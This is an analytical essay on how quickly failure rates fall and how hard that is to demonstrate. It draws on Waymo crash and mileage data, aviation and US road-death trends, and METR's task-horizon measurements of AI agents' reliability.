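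The failure rate falls tenfold when exposure grows by a factor of 10^(1/α). Engineers often find values of α between 0.3 and 0.5. That factor is 100 when α is 0.5 and more than 2,000 when α is 0.3.

For any fixed number of faults N, a rate that falls this slowly eventually exceeds N/(eT). So if a system follows the power law for a very long time, either people keep adding faults or they don't remove every fault they see. The law is a pattern in past data, and we can't tell from it which of these is happening.

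Waymo had about 24 injury crashes in the first 22 million miles and 183 in 271.3 million, which implies an α of only about 0.2. This probably understates how quickly the software has improved, because many of the crashes begin with another driver's mistake. If software changes can't prevent a fifth of a system's failures, even perfect software can reduce the total only fivefold.

### How fast a developer can demonstrate a fall

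If a system has not failed, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 3 divided by its exposure. The failure rate that a developer can demonstrate therefore falls only as fast as cumulative exposure grows, however good the system is.

Waymo's cumulative driverless mileage rose from 56.7 million miles in January 2025 to 271.3 million in June 2026, a factor of 4.8 in 17 months. If it kept growing by the same percentage each month, it would increase tenfold in about 25 months. If the fleet instead drove the same distance every quarter as it did in spring 2026, the next tenfold increase would take 12 years, and the one after that would take 120 years.

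Mileage grew more slowly over the longer record. Kalra and Paddock report that Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. Growth from that total to 271.3 million miles corresponds to a tenfold increase about every four and a half years, although the early cars had a human ready to take over.

These figures combine all releases. A release that stays in service for three months at the spring 2026 pace drives about 51 million miles. If there are no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on its death rate is 5.9 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human rate. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note that engineers have long used an old mechanical system's record to help assess its replacement, but that this is harder with software.

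As a failure rate falls, there are fewer failures to count unless exposure grows just as fast. If the rate falls tenfold over five years while annual exposure doubles, the count drops from 20 failures a year to 4.

It is easier to show that a system has improved over its whole history. Suppose its failure rate falls in proportion to 1/T. If it has 7 failures between 10 million and 100 million miles, it should have about 7 more between 100 million and 1 billion. Without any improvement, the second stretch would have about ten times as many failures as the first. If an unchanged system had 14 failures in total, the chance of 7 or more falling in the first stretch would be only about 1 in 10,000. The developer could therefore be confident that the system had improved greatly over the years and still know little about the current release.

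### How fast failure rates have fallen before

Commercial aviation has one of the best long records. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra's worldwide figures for passenger boardings per death. The last column below shows how long a tenfold fall in the death rate would take at each period's pace, measured between the midpoints of the periods.

| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement factor | Years per tenfold fall |
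|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 | – | – |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 | 30 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 | 42 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 | 32 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 | 21 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 | 31 |

Over the whole period the risk fell by a factor of 39, or about 7% a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 30 years. The 83% reduction on American commercial flights between 1998 and 2008 was much faster, equivalent to a tenfold fall in about 13 years.

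Death rates also vary widely around the worldwide average. In 2018–22, passengers in the group of countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the group with the best. This gap is almost as large as the worldwide improvement since the 1970s, so some of the remaining progress can come from adopting what safer countries already do.

Progress may have slowed more recently, but there have been too few accidents to be sure. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–25. The rate fell by a factor of 1.6 in nine years, and at that pace a tenfold fall would take 44 years. But the later period had only about 31 fatal accidents. Even if the earlier rate were exact, the 95% interval for the improvement factor would run from about 1.1 to 2.3, so a tenfold fall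 could take anywhere from 24 to about 180 years. IATA's measure of the risk of death almost tripled from 2024 to 2025, when two accidents accounted for 77% of the deaths on board.

IATA counts an accident without deaths only if the damage is severe enough, and one of its thresholds for severity has stayed at $1 million since 2005. Inflation has therefore brought less serious damage into the count, which hides some of the improvement in the overall accident rate.

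The American road death rate has fallen much more slowly. NHTSA records 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and the rate was 1.09 in 2013. NHTSA (2026) estimates 1.10 for 2025, which would mean no net fall since 2013.

| American road deaths per mile | Improvement factor | Years per tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 to 2023 | 13.5 | 88 |
| 1975 to 2024 | 2.8 | 110 |
| 1994 to 2013 | 1.6 | 95 |
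| 2013 to 2025 | 0.99 | no fall |
| 1994 to 2025 | 1.6 | 158 |

The first row comes from the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, which uses a different set of death records, and the second from IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026).

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the latest rate, for the first half of 2026, at 1.02, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025. It is too early to compare this with full-year rates, because rates tend to be lower in winter and spring. In 2014, for example, the rate was 0.99 in the first quarter and 1.03 in the second, but 1.08 for the whole year, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*.

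### Reasons to expect faster progress

Human drivers learn mostly from their own mistakes, but a repair to driving software can reach every car that runs it. In 1994 Americans drove about 13,400 miles per licensed driver. At that pace, one driver would take about 300 years to meet a situation that arises once in 4 million miles, while Waymo's fleet now meets it about once a week.

The historical figures also cover a mix of old and new machines. A better seat belt or brake reduces deaths only as people replace their cars. A software release can replace its predecessor everywhere within days, so its failure rate need not fall as slowly as a national fleet's.

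Quick retraining reduces the number of repeat failures. If a fault causes one failure per million miles in a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, each week of delay in repairing it leads to about 4 more failures. Simulation also helps, but simulated miles add to T in the bound only for faults that the simulator can reproduce.

Replacing one kind of system with another can also lower a failure rate in a single step. Waymo's injury crash rate is 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark. At the 1994–2013 pace, American road deaths per mile would take about 70 years to fall by that factor, though deaths and injury crashes are different measures. The switch from human drivers to software happens only once, so later improvements have to come from the software itself.

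### The argument from nines

Engineers often describe reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three, so each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI team, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that each nine takes about the same amount of work. This is why an impressive demonstration can come many years before a dependable product.

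Karpathy recalled that Tesla gained perhaps two or three nines during his five years there. That would be a tenfold fall in the failure rate every 20 to 30 months, more than ten times as fast as in commercial aviation. His estimate is a rough recollection, and early nines are easier to observe because failures are still common.

N/(eT) implies that each nine takes ten times as much exposure as the one before. His claim about effort can also be true if the same effort yields ten times as much exposure each time. A growing fleet or a faster simulator can provide this for a while. At its recent percentage growth rate, Waymo's total would increase tenfold again in about two years.

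Road exposure cannot grow like this indefinitely. Americans now drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, roughly 16,000 times Waymo's annual mileage at its spring 2026 pace. Even if Waymo replaced every driver in the country, its annual mileage could increase tenfold only about four times. After that, each additional nine of reliability would take ten times as long as the last, unless the developer found faults without waiting for them to occur.

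New faults can stop progress much earlier. Suppose each release removes half of the existing failure rate but adds new faults that cause 0.1 failures per million miles. Starting from 10 failures per million miles, the rate falls to 5.1, 2.65, 1.43 and 0.81 over the first four releases, a twelvefold improvement. That pace can't continue, because the rate can never fall below 0.2, where each release adds as much as it removes. To go further, the developer has to introduce fewer faults, which takes different work from finding old ones.

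Wider use can have a similar effect. US motor vehicle deaths rose from 22.9 per 100 million miles in 1904 to 40.4 in 1907, while annual mileage nearly doubled, according to FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026). The table doesn't give a cause, but new drivers and faster cars are plausible ones. A driverless service's death rate could also rise as the service expands to freeways and snowy cities.

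### What task lengths reveal about AI agents

Much of the evidence on the reliability of AI agents comes from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task an agent can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

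The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent might have a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If h is the 50% horizon, the probability of completing a task of length t is then

(1/2)^(t/h)

Setting this to 0.8 gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. If the model were right, growth in the horizon would directly measure the fall in the failure rate. If an agent's horizon doubled every six months, its failure rate per minute would fall tenfold in about 20 months.

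METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, do not fit a constant hazard. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant hazard would then imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The agent was much less reliable on short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest.

A comparison with another model from late 2025 also fits the constant-hazard account poorly. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer horizon at 50% reliability but a slightly shorter one at 80%. Both estimates are imprecise, but a rapidly growing 50% horizon doesn't guarantee an equal gain in reliability.

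One explanation is that tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a weakness that makes it fail 16% of tasks at every length, and a constant hazard on the rest. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, its 80% horizon would be 27 minutes, which is what METR measured. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating success to the logarithm of task length, and such a curve can also pass through both points. The table extends each account to higher success rates.

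| Success rate | Constant hazard | 16% fixed failures plus constant hazard | Logistic curve through both points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 93 min | 27 min | 27 min |
| 99% | 4 min | never | 7 seconds |
| 99.9% | 25 seconds | never | 0.1 seconds |

The two accounts that match both measurements give completely different results at the 99% level. Neither is likely to be right, since the agent probably does better on very easy tasks than either implies. The measurements at 50% and 80% contain very little information about failures that happen once in a thousand tasks.

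Adding more tests of the same kind would help only slowly. METR's original set had about 170 tasks, and by the rule of three, even a perfect score on 170 independent tasks could not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 57. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 different tasks without a failure. Scoring errors and repeated runs of the same tasks would weaken the evidence further, as they do in other tests of language models.

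Most of the failures METR counts are also harmless, because the agent only gives up or produces work that fails a check. An agent could therefore finish far more of its tasks and still delete someone's files just as often.
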